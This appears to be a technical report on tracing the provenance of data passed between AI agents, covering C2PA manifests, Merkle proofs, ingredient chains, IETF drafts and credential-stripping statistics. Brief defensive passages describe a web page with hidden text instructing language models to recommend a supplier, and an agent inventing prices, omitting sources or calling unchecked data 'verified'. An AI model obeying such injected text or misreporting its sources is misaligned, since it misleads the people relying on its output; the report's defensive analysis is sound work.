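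W's page can lose its binding before R receives anything. A publisher may have put a credential in the page's HTML, with a hash that covers the HTML, but many web tools convert pages to plain text. W would have to check the credential itself or send the original page along with the text. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* defines a JSON version of a manifest that agents can read easily, but nobody can verify that version independently, so R also has to keep the original manifest as evidence.

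### Raw bytes, canonical form or separate rows

D's operator can hash the table's raw bytes, a canonical form of the table, or each of its parts separately. The choice determines which changes to the table still pass the hash check and how much of the table P needs to run it.

| What D hashes | Changes that do not break the hash | What P needs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw bytes | None | The exact 400 bytes |
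| Canonical form | Spacing, field order, number notation | The whole table, in any notation |
| Each row separately, in canonical form | The same, and removal of other rows | One row and some extra hashes |

Hashing raw bytes is the simplest method and works for every kind of data, including W's page. It suits files and anything else that programs pass on without parsing. D can use it for the table by sending the table as base64, as the common JSON Web Signature format does, but gateways and logging tools must then decode the table to read the prices.

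Separate hashes become useful when R passes on only part of the table. Suppose that the table has eight rows and R's summary mentions three suppliers. R's contract with D may forbid it to forward the rest. With a single hash, P would need the whole table to check anything. Farley offers a way round this for the fields of a receipt, and D could apply it to rows. Each field becomes a small JSON object with its name, its value and at least 16 random bytes to prevent guessing. The software canonicalises and hashes each object. It then hashes these results in pairs, and the new results in pairs again, until one value is left:

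`leaf hash = SHA-256(0x00 || canonical object)`

`parent hash = SHA-256(0x01 || left hash || right hash)`

The symbol `||` means joining the bytes together, and the different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a parent as a leaf. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and C2PA uses such trees to check large videos piece by piece. D signs only the last value, the root. To prove that a row belongs to a table of eight, R sends the row, its random bytes, its position and three hashes from other branches. P's software recomputes the root and compares it with the signed one. A proof for a table of a million rows would need only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

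For D's small table, three rows with their proofs would take up more than the original 400 bytes, so the only reason to use the method is to keep the other rows private. The smallest sensible piece for D to hash is a whole row. If it hashed every price and supplier's name separately, R could put A's price next to B's name and both would verify. Farley's comparable rule for the evidence attached to a receipt forbids showing a result while hiding its source.

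R could still mislead P by leaving out the cheapest supplier. Farley's format signs the root but not the number of leaves, so a proof for the first row of a four-row table would also pass if R said the table had three rows. D should also sign the row count. P would then know that five of the eight rows were missing and could ask why.

For most results, D's best choice is to send canonical JSON with an ordinary C2PA data hash. If customers need to forward parts of a table, D can add a custom assertion containing a plain list of row hashes. For eight rows, the list takes 256 bytes, and its length reveals the row count. A tree is worth the extra work only for much larger tables. With either a list or a tree, P needs software that understands the custom assertion, because a standard C2PA validator checks the data against the hash of the whole table and would report a mismatch if given only three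 genuine rows.

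## Ingredient chains, which record what an output was made from

A hard binding connects D's manifest to D's table, but R sends P a summary and a chart instead of the table. R's software can connect each output to its sources by adding an ingredient assertion for each earlier asset used to make it. An ingredient may have its own manifest with its own ingredients, so the assertions form a chain that can reach back through several companies.

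### Three relationships

Every ingredient assertion must give the ingredient's relationship to the new asset. C2PA defines three values for this relationship, two of which require a matching entry in the list of actions.

| Value | Relationship to the new asset | Required action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parentOf` | The new asset is an edited or re-encoded version of the ingredient | `c2pa.opened` | R drops two columns from D's table and forwards the rest |
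| `componentOf` | The ingredient is one part of the new asset | `c2pa.placed` | R pastes D's table into a longer report |
| `inputTo` | The ingredient went into a computation, such as an AI model's, that produced or changed the asset | None | R's model reads D's table and writes a summary |

Agents will mostly need `inputTo`, because a language model seldom passes on its sources in their original form. If R marked the table as `componentOf` instead, P would wrongly expect to find the table itself in the summary. Developers can easily make this mistake, since `componentOf` is the default in the open-source C2PA library, according to its code on docs.rs. The Content Authenticity Initiative's documentation for open-source C2PA tools lists the title as an ingredient's only required property.

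### Prompts and reference files as ingredients

C2PA's July 2026 white paper explains how to record the "generation recipe" of an AI output with the `inputTo` relationship. The recipe consists of the prompts, reference images, random seed and any other inputs, each recorded as a separate ingredient. For a text prompt, the software stores the words in a separate assertion, and the ingredient points to them by address and hash. A type code marks them as a prompt, so other programs can recognise them without reading them. Another example stores an image model's settings as JSON, including the seed, a guidance scale of 7.5 and 50 inference steps. If a reference image has a manifest, its ingredient points to that manifest. The same relationship can link an output to the data set used to train the model. The technical specification also shows the model as an ingredient. For a private model, the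 entry gives a type, a version and a description but no file.

The ingredients of R's summary would include P's request, D's table, W's page, the standing instructions from R's operator and the model. If the operator wants to keep its instructions secret, R's software can store them at a web address and record only the address and the hash. A validator doesn't have to fetch external data, and the claim remains valid if it can't. The operator could therefore keep the instructions behind a login and open them to an auditor later. If the file is short, the operator should add random bytes to it before hashing.

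Embedded prompts need more care because they can reveal a company's commercial information and, as the white paper warns, may contain personal information. Embedded data goes into every later manifest store that includes the asset, unless someone redacts it. Suppose P's request states the highest price P will pay. If R embeds the request and P attaches the full chain to its order, the supplier can read P's limit.

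### The chain behind P's order

If everyone takes part, the chain looks like this:

```
P's request --+
D's table ----+-- inputTo --> R's summary --+
W's page -----+                             +-- inputTo --> P's order
D's table ------- inputTo --> R's chart ----+
```

R's software builds its part of the chain when it makes the summary's manifest. It validates D's manifest and copies it into the summary's manifest store. It then writes two references into the ingredient assertion, one to D's manifest and one to the signature inside it, each with a hash. After the software does the same for W, the store holds three manifests, for the summary, the table and the page. P's request has no manifest, so R embeds the request's text. The chart's store holds two manifests, because only the table went into the chart.

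P's software imports both stores when it makes the order, and D's manifest arrives twice. Every manifest has a unique identifier, so the software detects the matching identifiers and compares the hashes of the two copies. The hashes are equal, so it keeps one copy. The order's store ends up with five manifests.

Copies of a manifest with the same identifier may also differ. If the only difference is a redacted assertion in one copy, the software keeps the redacted copy. If different programs have redacted different assertions, it applies both sets of redactions. In all other cases it keeps both copies and adds a version number to the incoming copy's identifier, so a damaged manifest can't silently replace a good one.

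R may use an ingredient that fails validation, provided its software records the failure. C2PA treats this record as an explicit statement that somebody acknowledged the errors and proceeded. That interpretation is reasonable when a picture editor sees a warning and uses the photograph anyway. But R's software may have continued automatically, so P should not assume that anyone made a decision.

Today W would probably supply no credential. R can still list the page as an ingredient, with an entry like this:

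| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `relationship` | `inputTo` |
| `dc:title` | The page's title |
| `dc:format` | `text/plain` |
| `data` | Address and hash of R's saved copy of the 8,000 characters |
| `description` | The page's original address, and a note that W fetched it |
| `metadata` | Date and time |
| `activeManifest`, `claimSignature`, `validationResults` | Absent |

All of this is R's own statement. The hash should cover R's saved copy rather than the original page, because the publisher may change the page at any time and W's conversion to plain text has already changed the bytes. The white paper also describes a source-type field for ingredients without a manifest, in which R could state that a model generated the content. R can seldom determine whether a person or a model wrote a web page, so it usually has no basis for filling in the field.

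A validator may give no warning about the missing credential. Under version 2.3, it reports "unknown provenance" for an ingredient without a manifest, except when the relationship is `inputTo`. The July white paper, based on version 2.4, describes the same report for `inputTo` ingredients. The version 2.3 exception makes sense for prompts, which rarely have credentials, but it also means a validator could return a clean result for a summary that relies on an anonymous web page. P's software should therefore check for a missing `activeManifest` field rather than rely on the validator.

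### Validation down the chain

A validator starts with the newest manifest and follows the ingredient assertions, listing every manifest and redaction it finds. C2PA then allows a full or quick check of each manifest. A full check covers the manifest's signature, time-stamp, revocation status and assertions. In a quick check, the validator only hashes the manifest and compares the result with the hash in the ingredient assertion.

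The quick check is for validators that trust the program that added the ingredient, since that program has already validated the manifest. P should use the full check for D's manifest. Otherwise P would be relying on R to have verified D's signature, and D signed the table so that P wouldn't have to rely on R.

R's software must store its own validation results in each ingredient assertion that refers to a manifest. If P's validator gets a different result, perhaps because D's certificate authority has since revoked the certificate, it reports both results. The white paper's example of a reference image leaves out the validation results, so an ingredient copied exactly from it would fail validation under version 2.3.

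Even the full check doesn't cover an ingredient's hard binding, because a finished asset normally doesn't contain the original files. P has D's manifest, which includes the table's hash, but can't check the hash without the table. R's stored results may record that the hash matched, but P can't confirm this. A dishonest R could therefore take D's genuine manifest for last week's table and attach it to a summary of invented prices.

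R can close this gap by embedding the table as the ingredient's data, which adds only 400 bytes. P's software then hashes the table and compares the result with the hard binding in D's manifest. Standard validators don't make this comparison, so P needs extra code. If R's contract forbids forwarding the whole table, P can check individual rows instead, as long as D has signed the row hashes.

### Redaction in earlier manifests

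Redaction is visible because the redacting program lists the redacted assertion's address in its own claim. The address includes the assertion's label, so P can see what kind of information is missing. The program either removes the whole assertion or leaves its labelled box in place, filled with zeros. It should also add a "redacted" action with a reason, such as personal information or a trade secret. If R deletes `com.example.tool-call` from D's manifest, P loses the date of the prices and the hash of the arguments. P's operator can set P to reject any price table without that assertion.

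Redaction changes the manifest, so its hash no longer matches the one in an earlier ingredient assertion. The assertion therefore has a separate reference to the signature, which redaction doesn't change. The validator uses that reference and does a full check.

A program can also redact an ingredient assertion to remove a whole branch of the chain. Suppose P doesn't want the supplier to know that P uses D. P's software deletes the table's ingredient assertion from the summary's manifest. C2PA then requires the software to remove D's manifest too, unless something else still refers to that manifest. The chart still refers to it, so P also has to redact the chart's ingredient assertion. The supplier could still see that P had removed a source from each of R's outputs.

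A program cannot redact an assertion in the manifest it is creating, and validators reject any claim that includes such a redaction. The program can omit the information instead, which, unlike redaction, leaves no trace.

### How manifest stores grow

Copying every earlier manifest works well for a photograph that passes through three editing programs. Agents may use far more sources. Suppose that every step in a job combines three fresh inputs, each with its own chain. The store holds 4 manifests after one step, 13 after two and 40 after three. After four steps it holds

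`1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121`

manifests. At 5 kilobytes each, they take up about 600 kilobytes. If R embedded them in its 300-word summary as invisible characters, they would occupy about 2.4 megabytes. With ten inputs per step instead of three, the last store would hold 11,111 manifests and take up about 55 megabytes.

Dropping duplicates is essential in a conversation, where messages cite the same items repeatedly. Suppose two agents exchange 50 messages and each message cites all the earlier ones. If duplicates were kept, the last message's store would contain 2^49 manifests, or about 563 trillion, instead of 50. Even without duplicates, agents that send the whole store with every message transfer 1 + 2 + ... + 50 = 1,275 manifests, or about 6.4 megabytes at 5 kilobytes each.

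Even that figure is much too low, because the manifests themselves get bigger. When a program adds an ingredient, C2PA requires it to store validation results for that ingredient and also an entry for every ingredient assertion further down the chain. Read literally, this rule gives the manifest of message 50 a total of

`50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600`

such entries. Each contains an address of nearly 100 bytes, so the addresses alone take up almost 2 megabytes in that one manifest. The last store as a whole would have 249,900 entries, with about 24 megabytes of addresses.

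The agents can avoid most of this by citing only the previous message. The last store still holds 50 manifests but only 1,176 of these entries, and a validator can still reach every earlier message through the chain. However, the record no longer shows which messages the model received. If R's software dropped the first 20 messages from the context window to save space, the chain would look the same.

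Sending hashes in place of old manifests saves even more. P's software already has the manifests from earlier messages, so each new message needs only its own manifest and the hashes of those it cites. Over the whole conversation, the agents would transfer 50 manifests and 1,225 hashes, with the hashes totaling 39 kilobytes. C2PA's standard fields don't allow this, because the reference to an ingredient's manifest can only point inside the same store. R's operator could configure its software to put the manifests' addresses and hashes in a custom assertion instead of copying the manifests. A standard validator would then treat the ingredients as having no manifests, so P would again need extra code.

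A hash is useful only as long as somebody keeps the manifest it refers to. If D deletes its records after 30 days, an auditor who arrives six months later will have the hash but not the manifest. P should therefore collect every record behind an order when it places the order, and keep them in its own archive.

The white paper mentions a more drastic remedy, in which the software prunes a branch of the chain and describes it in a single ingredient entry. This saves the most space, but P would have only R's account of that branch.

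### Supplied inputs and influential inputs

An ingredient entry shows that R claims to have supplied an input, but not that the input affected the output. R's model might have generated prices from its training instead of using D's table. The manifest would be the same, and D's valid signature would make the invented prices look well supported.

C2PA lets R mark the part of an ingredient that it used, such as a range of pages or ten seconds of audio. It also has a rating code for an ingredient that isn't visible in the finished asset, such as a photograph hidden behind another. These details wouldn't help P much, because they would again be R's own statements, and nobody can tell by looking at a recommendation whether W's page affected it.

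P can at least check the facts. If the summary gives supplier A's price as 100, P's software can look for that price in the signed table. A match doesn't prove that the model got the number there, but P mainly needs to know that the table supports it.

Judgements are harder to check. R could test whether W's page affects which supplier it recommends by running the job several times with the page and several times without it, since a model's answers vary. P can't run this test itself, because A2A gives it no access to R's process.

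For an investigation, a list of everything R provided is more useful than a list of what visibly affected the summary. Suppose W's page is a supplier's advertisement, with hidden text that instructs language models to recommend that supplier. The summary may recommend the supplier without quoting or mentioning the page. An investigator who had only the sources visible in the summary would not find the page that caused the recommendation.

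The ingredient list must be complete to serve this purpose, and C2PA has no way to ensure that. R can leave out W's page, and every check will still pass. The specification lets a signer declare that its list of actions is complete, but it has no equivalent for ingredients. R's operator could declare the ingredient list complete in a custom assertion. P still couldn't detect a false declaration, but it would have signed evidence against R if the omission were discovered.

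R's operator can prevent accidental omissions by having the runtime, which assembles the model's input, add an ingredient for each item it includes. Deliberate omissions are harder to catch, because someone other than R has to hold evidence of the missing input. For example, W could keep signed receipts for its calls, and an auditor could compare them with R's list.

### The intent chain, a log outside the message

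The Internet-Draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the chain in an external log. Internet-Drafts are working documents for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

In the draft's motivating example, a hostile input causes agent A to produce a harmful instruction, a safety filter misses it, and agent B acts on it. A's operator then denies that A produced the instruction and blames a later program. Under the proposal, each agent signs hashes of its inputs and outputs, so an investigator could disprove the denial.

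The record takes shape in four steps:

1. Each agent or filter writes an entry with its identity, the hash of its input, the hash of its output and the time.
2. It signs the entry and adds it to a registry, an append-only log with a separate section for each session.
3. The hashes of all the entries in a session form a Merkle tree.
4. An authorisation server puts the root of the tree in the access token, the signed pass that an agent shows to a service.

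The root takes about 64 bytes however long the log becomes. Krishnan and colleagues expect chains of 20 to 50 entries or more, which they consider too large to send with every request. The root covers only the entries that existed when the server issued the token, so later entries are not covered until the next token.

For ordinary requests, the receiving service checks the token's signature and confirms that the token contains a root. The draft recommends full verification only for high-risk operations such as deletions and transfers, and P's order might well count as one. After an incident, an investigator fetches the log, rebuilds the tree and compares its root with the one in the archived token. The investigator then verifies each signature and checks that each entry's output hash equals the next entry's input hash. A mismatch between those hashes is supposed to mean that somebody changed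 the content between two steps without recording it.

The draft is particularly good for simple, rule-based processing. If a program applies a fixed rule, its entry also includes the rule's hash, and an investigator can run the rule again. R could use such an entry when it drops columns from D's table. Anyone with the original table and the rule could then confirm that R had changed nothing else.

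However, the matching rule cannot represent R's summary, because R merges two sources. The log would look like this:

| Entry | Input | Output | Input matches previous output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | R's query | Price table | No previous entry |
| W | Address of the page | Page | No |
| R | Table and page | Summary | No |

An investigator who followed the rule would find two broken links, although nobody had tampered with anything. Swapping D and W wouldn't help. Agents working in parallel would cause the same false alarms because their entries would alternate in the log.

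R could avoid the mismatches by treating its whole context window as the content:

| Entry | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| After D's reply | P's request | Request and table |
| After W's reply | Request and table | Request, table and page |
| After the model's answer | Request, table and page | Summary and chart |

Now every link matches. But D never sees P's request, so it can't compute the hash of the request and the table together. R therefore has to sign all three entries, and P must again trust R's account of what D sent.

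P's and R's companies would also have to agree on a registry, because when several organisations are involved, their authorisation servers all add entries to the same one. Requests can continue if the registry goes down, since services need only the token, but nobody can investigate if the companies lose it permanently. The draft therefore recommends keeping copies of the log and archiving the tokens separately.

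### The Agent Transaction Protocol, with several parents per record

*Agent Transaction Protocol (ATP)* (Bates, 2026), another Internet-Draft, allows each record to have any number of parents. A record describes one action and includes the time, the agent, the type of action, the hash of the input and usually the hash of the output. The software canonicalises the record with JCS and hashes it to produce the record's identifier, which the issuer then signs. Each record includes the identifiers of its parents.

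This fits the purchase example without any workaround. R's record for the summary lists D's and W's records as parents, and its record for the chart lists only D's. P's record for the order lists both of R's. The chain has the same structure as C2PA's, but each link adds only one hash, because nobody copies the earlier records into the new one.

ATP also has a "relay" record, in which the issuer states that it forwarded something without changing it. According to Bates, the signature proves only that the issuer made this statement. If a validator can't check the original, it should report the relay as "asserted" instead of "verified". W could use such a record for a page that it passed on unchanged, but not for one that it converted to plain text.

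A validator can check a single record, a fixed number of generations or the whole chain. It can also accept a chain with certain records withheld for confidentiality. For example, R could give P the identifier of D's record and declare that it was withholding the contents. This would show P that a source existed, and an auditor with permission could inspect the record later. The validator must list withheld records separately from those it couldn't find and those that failed validation.

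ATP doesn't define how P finds R's public key, how P fetches D's record from another company or how the records are sent. Bates acknowledges that two strangers would have to settle these matters outside the protocol, and P and R are strangers.

The protocol also doesn't ensure that the listed inputs are complete or relevant. R decides which parents to list, and a listed parent may not have influenced the result. Someone who controls the storage can also hide a record. P may notice that a parent is missing, but can't tell whether someone hid the record or nobody wrote it. Bates suggests publishing the identifiers in an independent append-only log, which would prove that a record had existed but wouldn't reveal a source that nobody had recorded.

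Both drafts are first versions, not standards, and an Internet-Draft is valid for six months at most. The intent chain draft, dated 18 March 2026, expires on 19 September 2026, and the ATP draft, dated 10 May, expires on 11 November. The Bates draft was an individual submission that no IETF group had adopted. Developers can still borrow from both designs, but P can't expect another company's agent to support either.

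## How often credentials are stripped, and why

An ingredient chain helps P only if the manifests reach P. Stripping occurs when software that handles an asset removes its manifest, whether on purpose or not. The published figures come from media platforms and websites, and they measure three things: whether a platform keeps a credential, whether it labels AI content, and how many files have a credential at all.

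### Whether platforms keep the credential

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) is the most direct test, and also the smallest. Reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that it had a Content Credential issued by OpenAI. In October 2025 they posted the clip on eight social platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the credential. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip wasn't ordinary footage, in a description viewers had to click to open.

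Eight removals out of eight suggest that stripping was normal practice at the time, though a single clip can't give a reliable rate. Membership of C2PA made no visible difference. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several large platforms, were on its steering committee, and TikTok was an ordinary member. TikTok has since joined the steering committee too, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

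*Digital Provenance*, a page by the consultancy Rubinlake, mentions a newer test, a June 2026 study by AI Identifiers, in which three of nine major platforms accepted signed files automatically. At the others, the files ran into transfer limits, moderation steps or older publishing systems that strip metadata. Even a platform that accepts a signed file can serve viewers a copy without the credential. Rubinlake also cites a RAND commentary, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, for its warning against expecting too much security from such systems.

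The Post also reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the credential nor the visible watermark. This matters more for agents than the article's main result, because agents use developer interfaces of this kind and their files may never have had a credential.

### Whether platforms label AI content

Outsiders can easily observe whether platforms label AI-generated content, and Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, has audited these labels twice. In autumn 2025 it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

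IPTC (2026), which maintains the vocabulary of source types, compared the March results with the metadata each generator writes. OpenAI and Google put the source type in a C2PA manifest. Meta's generator uses the same vocabulary in an older, unsigned metadata field and apparently adds no manifest.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What the platform seemed to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Manifests from OpenAI and Google |
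| Pinterest | 67% | Manifests from OpenAI, and Meta's older field |
| YouTube | About half | OpenAI's files, but not Meta's older field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's older field |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | The older field, but not manifests |

LinkedIn and Pinterest reached the same score for different reasons, so the percentages depend heavily on the mix of generators in the sample. With more files from Meta, LinkedIn would have done worse and Pinterest better. Pinterest missed Google's files because Google and OpenAI use different versions of the C2PA specification, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's simpler manifests. The same could happen to P. Even if R passes on D's manifest intact, P's validator might support only an older version of the specification and fail to read the manifest.

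None of these figures measures how often platforms keep the manifest. A platform can read the manifest at upload, show a label and then delete the manifest. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. R would do much the same if it checked D's signature, discarded the manifest and told P that the prices were "verified". P would learn the result of the check but couldn't repeat it.

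### How many files have a credential

IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* gives results from Metawatch, a crawler that samples images on news sites. By 1 July 2026 it had analysed 6,845 images and found manifests in 15, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two; none of these signers is a camera maker. Thirteen manifests were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one belonged to an image that had changed after signing. IPTC says such changes are typically made by a content delivery network (CDN), a group of servers that delivers copies of a site's files and often recompresses them.

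The 0.22% figure depends on both how many images were signed and how many of those kept their manifests. If publishers' sources had signed 1% of the images, more than three-quarters of the manifests would have been lost. If they had signed 0.25%, about one in eight would have been lost. The crawler retrieves only the published copy, so it can't distinguish these cases.

Readers' experience is consistent with a very low figure. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) reports on two weeks with a Digimarc browser extension that displays credentials on web images. PetaPixel found the extension mostly useless but blamed C2PA's uneven adoption rather than the extension itself.

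### Why media software drops the manifest

The most common technical cause is re-encoding. Platforms rarely deliver the exact file a user uploaded. Their software decodes the picture and writes new copies in several sizes and formats, and an encoder that doesn't support the manifest leaves it out. Gupta, in *Implement Content Credentials*, warns that resizers, format converters and thumbnail generators do this by default and still report success. A publisher can therefore lose its own credentials without noticing.

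If an encoder copies the old manifest into the new file, the manifest's hash won't match the new bytes. To avoid this, the encoder has to make and sign a new manifest with the original as its parent, which requires a certificate and a private key. *Preserving C2PA Manifests Across the Media Production Workflow*, a guide from the certificate vendor SSL.com, recommends signing a new manifest, and says that encoders that can't yet sign should at least pass existing manifests through. The recipient would then see a hash mismatch, which is more informative than no manifest because the original signer is still identified, but a strict program would reject the file.

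Privacy is a second cause. Photo metadata can include the location and details of the camera, so many services delete all metadata as a precaution, including the manifest. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, illustrates the risk with a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A filmmaker wants to send footage to reporters anonymously, but her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. A platform that wanted to redact only the personal assertions would have to sign a new manifest, so deleting everything is much simpler.

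A manifest's size matters mainly for small files. C2PA suggests reserving 25 kilobytes for a manifest, which may be larger than a whole thumbnail, and a large platform serves enormous numbers of thumbnails.

All these problems have known solutions, so the deeper cause is that platforms have had little reason to pay for them. Platforms pay for signing and storage, while viewers, photographers and rival services benefit. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA and "simply need the will to prioritize it".

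R's operator has a similar conflict of interest, because forwarding D's manifest takes effort and reveals a supplier. But P's company is a paying customer and can require the manifests by contract, which a social media user can't do. The incentive problem should therefore be easier to solve between companies' agents than it has been on social media.

### What the law requires

Starting 1 January 2027, California will prohibit some stripping of credentials. The governor approved the current text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), on 30 September 2026. Large online platforms must detect provenance data, show users whether it identifies content as AI-generated or as captured by a device, and let them inspect it. To the extent technically feasible, platforms also may not "knowingly strip" system provenance data or digital signatures from content uploaded to or downloaded from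 the platform. System provenance data describes the device or service that made the content rather than the user. The law covers only data that complies or works with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body.

Both qualifications leave room for argument. A platform might say that its image resizer drops manifests by default and that nobody decided to strip them, although this defence weakens once somebody has published a test of the platform. The law also doesn't require platforms to maintain or display personal information. According to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), which gives the act as amended that year, the penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

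The same act has applied to AI providers since 2 August 2026. It requires them to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate, but not in text, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. The threshold was one million monthly users, but another law, SB 1000, has since broadened the definition of a provider, as *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains. Providers must also require their licensees by contract to keep the disclosure feature, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). If a licensee disables it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering this. R's operator therefore can't switch the disclosure off to simplify its files if it licenses an image generator from a covered provider.

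From 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form. The European Commission published an accompanying code on 10 June, which its *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes as voluntary. Companies that sign the code combine digitally signed metadata with invisible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). A C2PA manifest is one form of signed metadata. The European rules also cover text, and Masnick reports that they led Anthropic to watermark its models' writing.

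These laws cover little of the traffic between P, R, D and W. Under the 2025 definitions, California's platform rules apply to public social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They don't apply to an MCP server or a company's gateway. The rules could still help if W fetches a picture from a large social network in 2027, because the picture is more likely to arrive with its credential.

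Article 50 probably applies to R's summary, because a model wrote it and the providers' duty covers generated content in general. But SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the purpose as helping people recognise such content, and regulators may care little about text that only another program reads. The required mark would identify the summary as artificial, but P already has that information. The duty doesn't extend to the summary's sources, and it doesn't cover D's table because no model generated the prices.

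### How agent software loses a record

The platform tests, label audits and image crawl did not cover agent software, so their figures don't measure how often it loses credentials. But every way that media software loses them has a close equivalent in the purchase example.

The simplest loss occurs when R receives the price table. D has put the manifest in the metadata of its MCP result. R's client library extracts the text from the result and passes it to the program that assembles the model's input. The manifest should stay out of the context window, but if the library returns only the text, the rest of R's software cannot check or save the manifest.

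Frameworks, the libraries used to build agents, cause a second loss. They convert incoming messages into their own internal format so that one program can work with many models and protocols. If that format has fields for text, images and the tool's name but none for arbitrary metadata, the conversion drops D's manifest, just as an encoder that didn't recognise it would. D's record can be lost again when R replies, because it arrived in an MCP result but R answers P with an A2A artifact. R's developers have to write code to copy the record across, and the two protocols have no common name for the metadata entry that holds it.

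The summary can also lose its manifest if R embeds that manifest as invisible characters. Attackers can use the same characters to hide instructions that a model reads but people can't see, so a cautious operator deletes all such characters from incoming text. This deletes the manifest too, much as a platform's privacy clean-up removes credentials. Storing the manifest separately avoids most of the problem. But if the summary contains a heart symbol followed by an ordinary variation selector, R's hash covers that selector, and a filter that deletes it breaks the hard binding.

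Length limits can also remove embedded records. Some software cuts off the end of long inputs, including any manifest placed there. Search indexes for language models usually divide documents into short passages, so even if W's page had a manifest, most passages would lack it, and none would match the hash of the whole page. P's software may also shrink the chart's PNG before showing it to a model and save the new file without the manifest, as happens with other media.

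Provenance is lost most thoroughly when a summary replaces its source. When an agent on a long job fills its context window, its software may use a model to condense the earlier steps and then delete the originals. D's table might become the sentence "Supplier A charges 100 and supplier B charges 112". No hash check can connect this sentence with the table, and a week later the agent may read it in its stored notes as an established fact. R's software can prevent this by treating the condensed version as a new asset, with the saved table as an `inputTo` ingredient.

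Losing one manifest store can remove more than one record. If P's client drops the store attached to the summary, it loses D's and W's manifests as well as R's. The chart's store still contains D's manifest, but W's is gone.

Operators can measure their own losses. Gupta recommends that publishers sign a test file, download it from the live site in every size and format, and verify each copy. R's operator could do the same by having a test tool return a signed table, sending the table along every route to a test recipient, and counting how many records still verify on arrival. A framework update can introduce a new loss without causing an error, so the operator should repeat the test after each update.

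### Survival over several hops

Even a small loss at each hop becomes a large one over a long chain. If each hop keeps the record with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that it survives *n* hops is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

`survival = p^n`

The values of *p* in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Probability of keeping the record at each hop | After 3 hops | After 5 hops | After 10 hops |
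|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% |

D's manifest has to travel from D to R, from R to P and, if the supplier wants evidence, from P to T. If each hop preserved the manifest 90% of the time, it would survive all three 73% of the time. Each gateway is another place where it could be lost. For 95% of records to survive ten hops, each hop would have to keep about 99.5% of them.

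The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because software tends to keep a given field every time or never. If every agent in a chain uses the same framework, and 90% of chains use a framework that keeps the record, then 90% of records survive whether the chain has five hops or ten. But a chain with nine perfect hops and one that always strips the record loses every record, even though its hops keep 90% on average. An operator will therefore gain more from finding and fixing the worst hop than from small improvements at every hop.

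### What a missing record means

When a price table arrives without a manifest, P cannot tell why from the table alone. D may not sign its tables, software along the way may have dropped the manifest by accident, R may have removed it to hide its supplier, or an attacker may have altered the prices and removed the manifest to hide the change.

How suspicious P should be of a table without a record depends on how often genuine tables arrive without one. For another example, suppose one table in 100 is false, false tables never have a valid manifest, and every table makes five hops.

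| Share of genuine tables that D and others sign | Kept at each hop | Genuine tables that arrive without a record | Chance that a table without a record is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 90% | 41% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 99.9% | 0.5% | 67% |

In the first three rows, P can infer almost nothing from the missing record. A missing record is a strong warning only when nearly everyone signs and almost no records are lost. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) makes a related point about media. To deter people from removing credentials, a checker would have to treat a missing one as suspicious, which makes sense only if creators attach credentials to all content, synthetic or not. The paper adds that this assumes a fairly stable and centralised environment without adversaries, which doesn't describe the open web.

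Suspicion can also harm honest parties. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) urge the industry to prevent people from discrediting authentic media that has no provenance data. They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. If P rejected every unsigned table, a comparable attack would be easy. A supplier with access to a gateway could strip the manifests from tables that favour its competitors, and P would discard accurate prices.

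Leniency about missing manifests, however, lets attackers avoid the hash check. If P withholds a table with a failed hash but accepts one with no manifest, an attacker who changes a price will also delete the manifest. The hash check then catches only accidents and careless attackers.

P can avoid this dilemma by setting separate expectations for each source. A missing credential means little on the open web, but it means a lot if D's contract requires it to sign every table. Email does something similar with DMARC, which lets a domain's owner publish instructions for handling messages that use the domain as their sender address but fail authentication. D's operator could publish a signed statement that all its price tables since a certain date have manifests. P would fetch the statement from D's own address, so that R or a gateway couldn't remove it along with the manifest.

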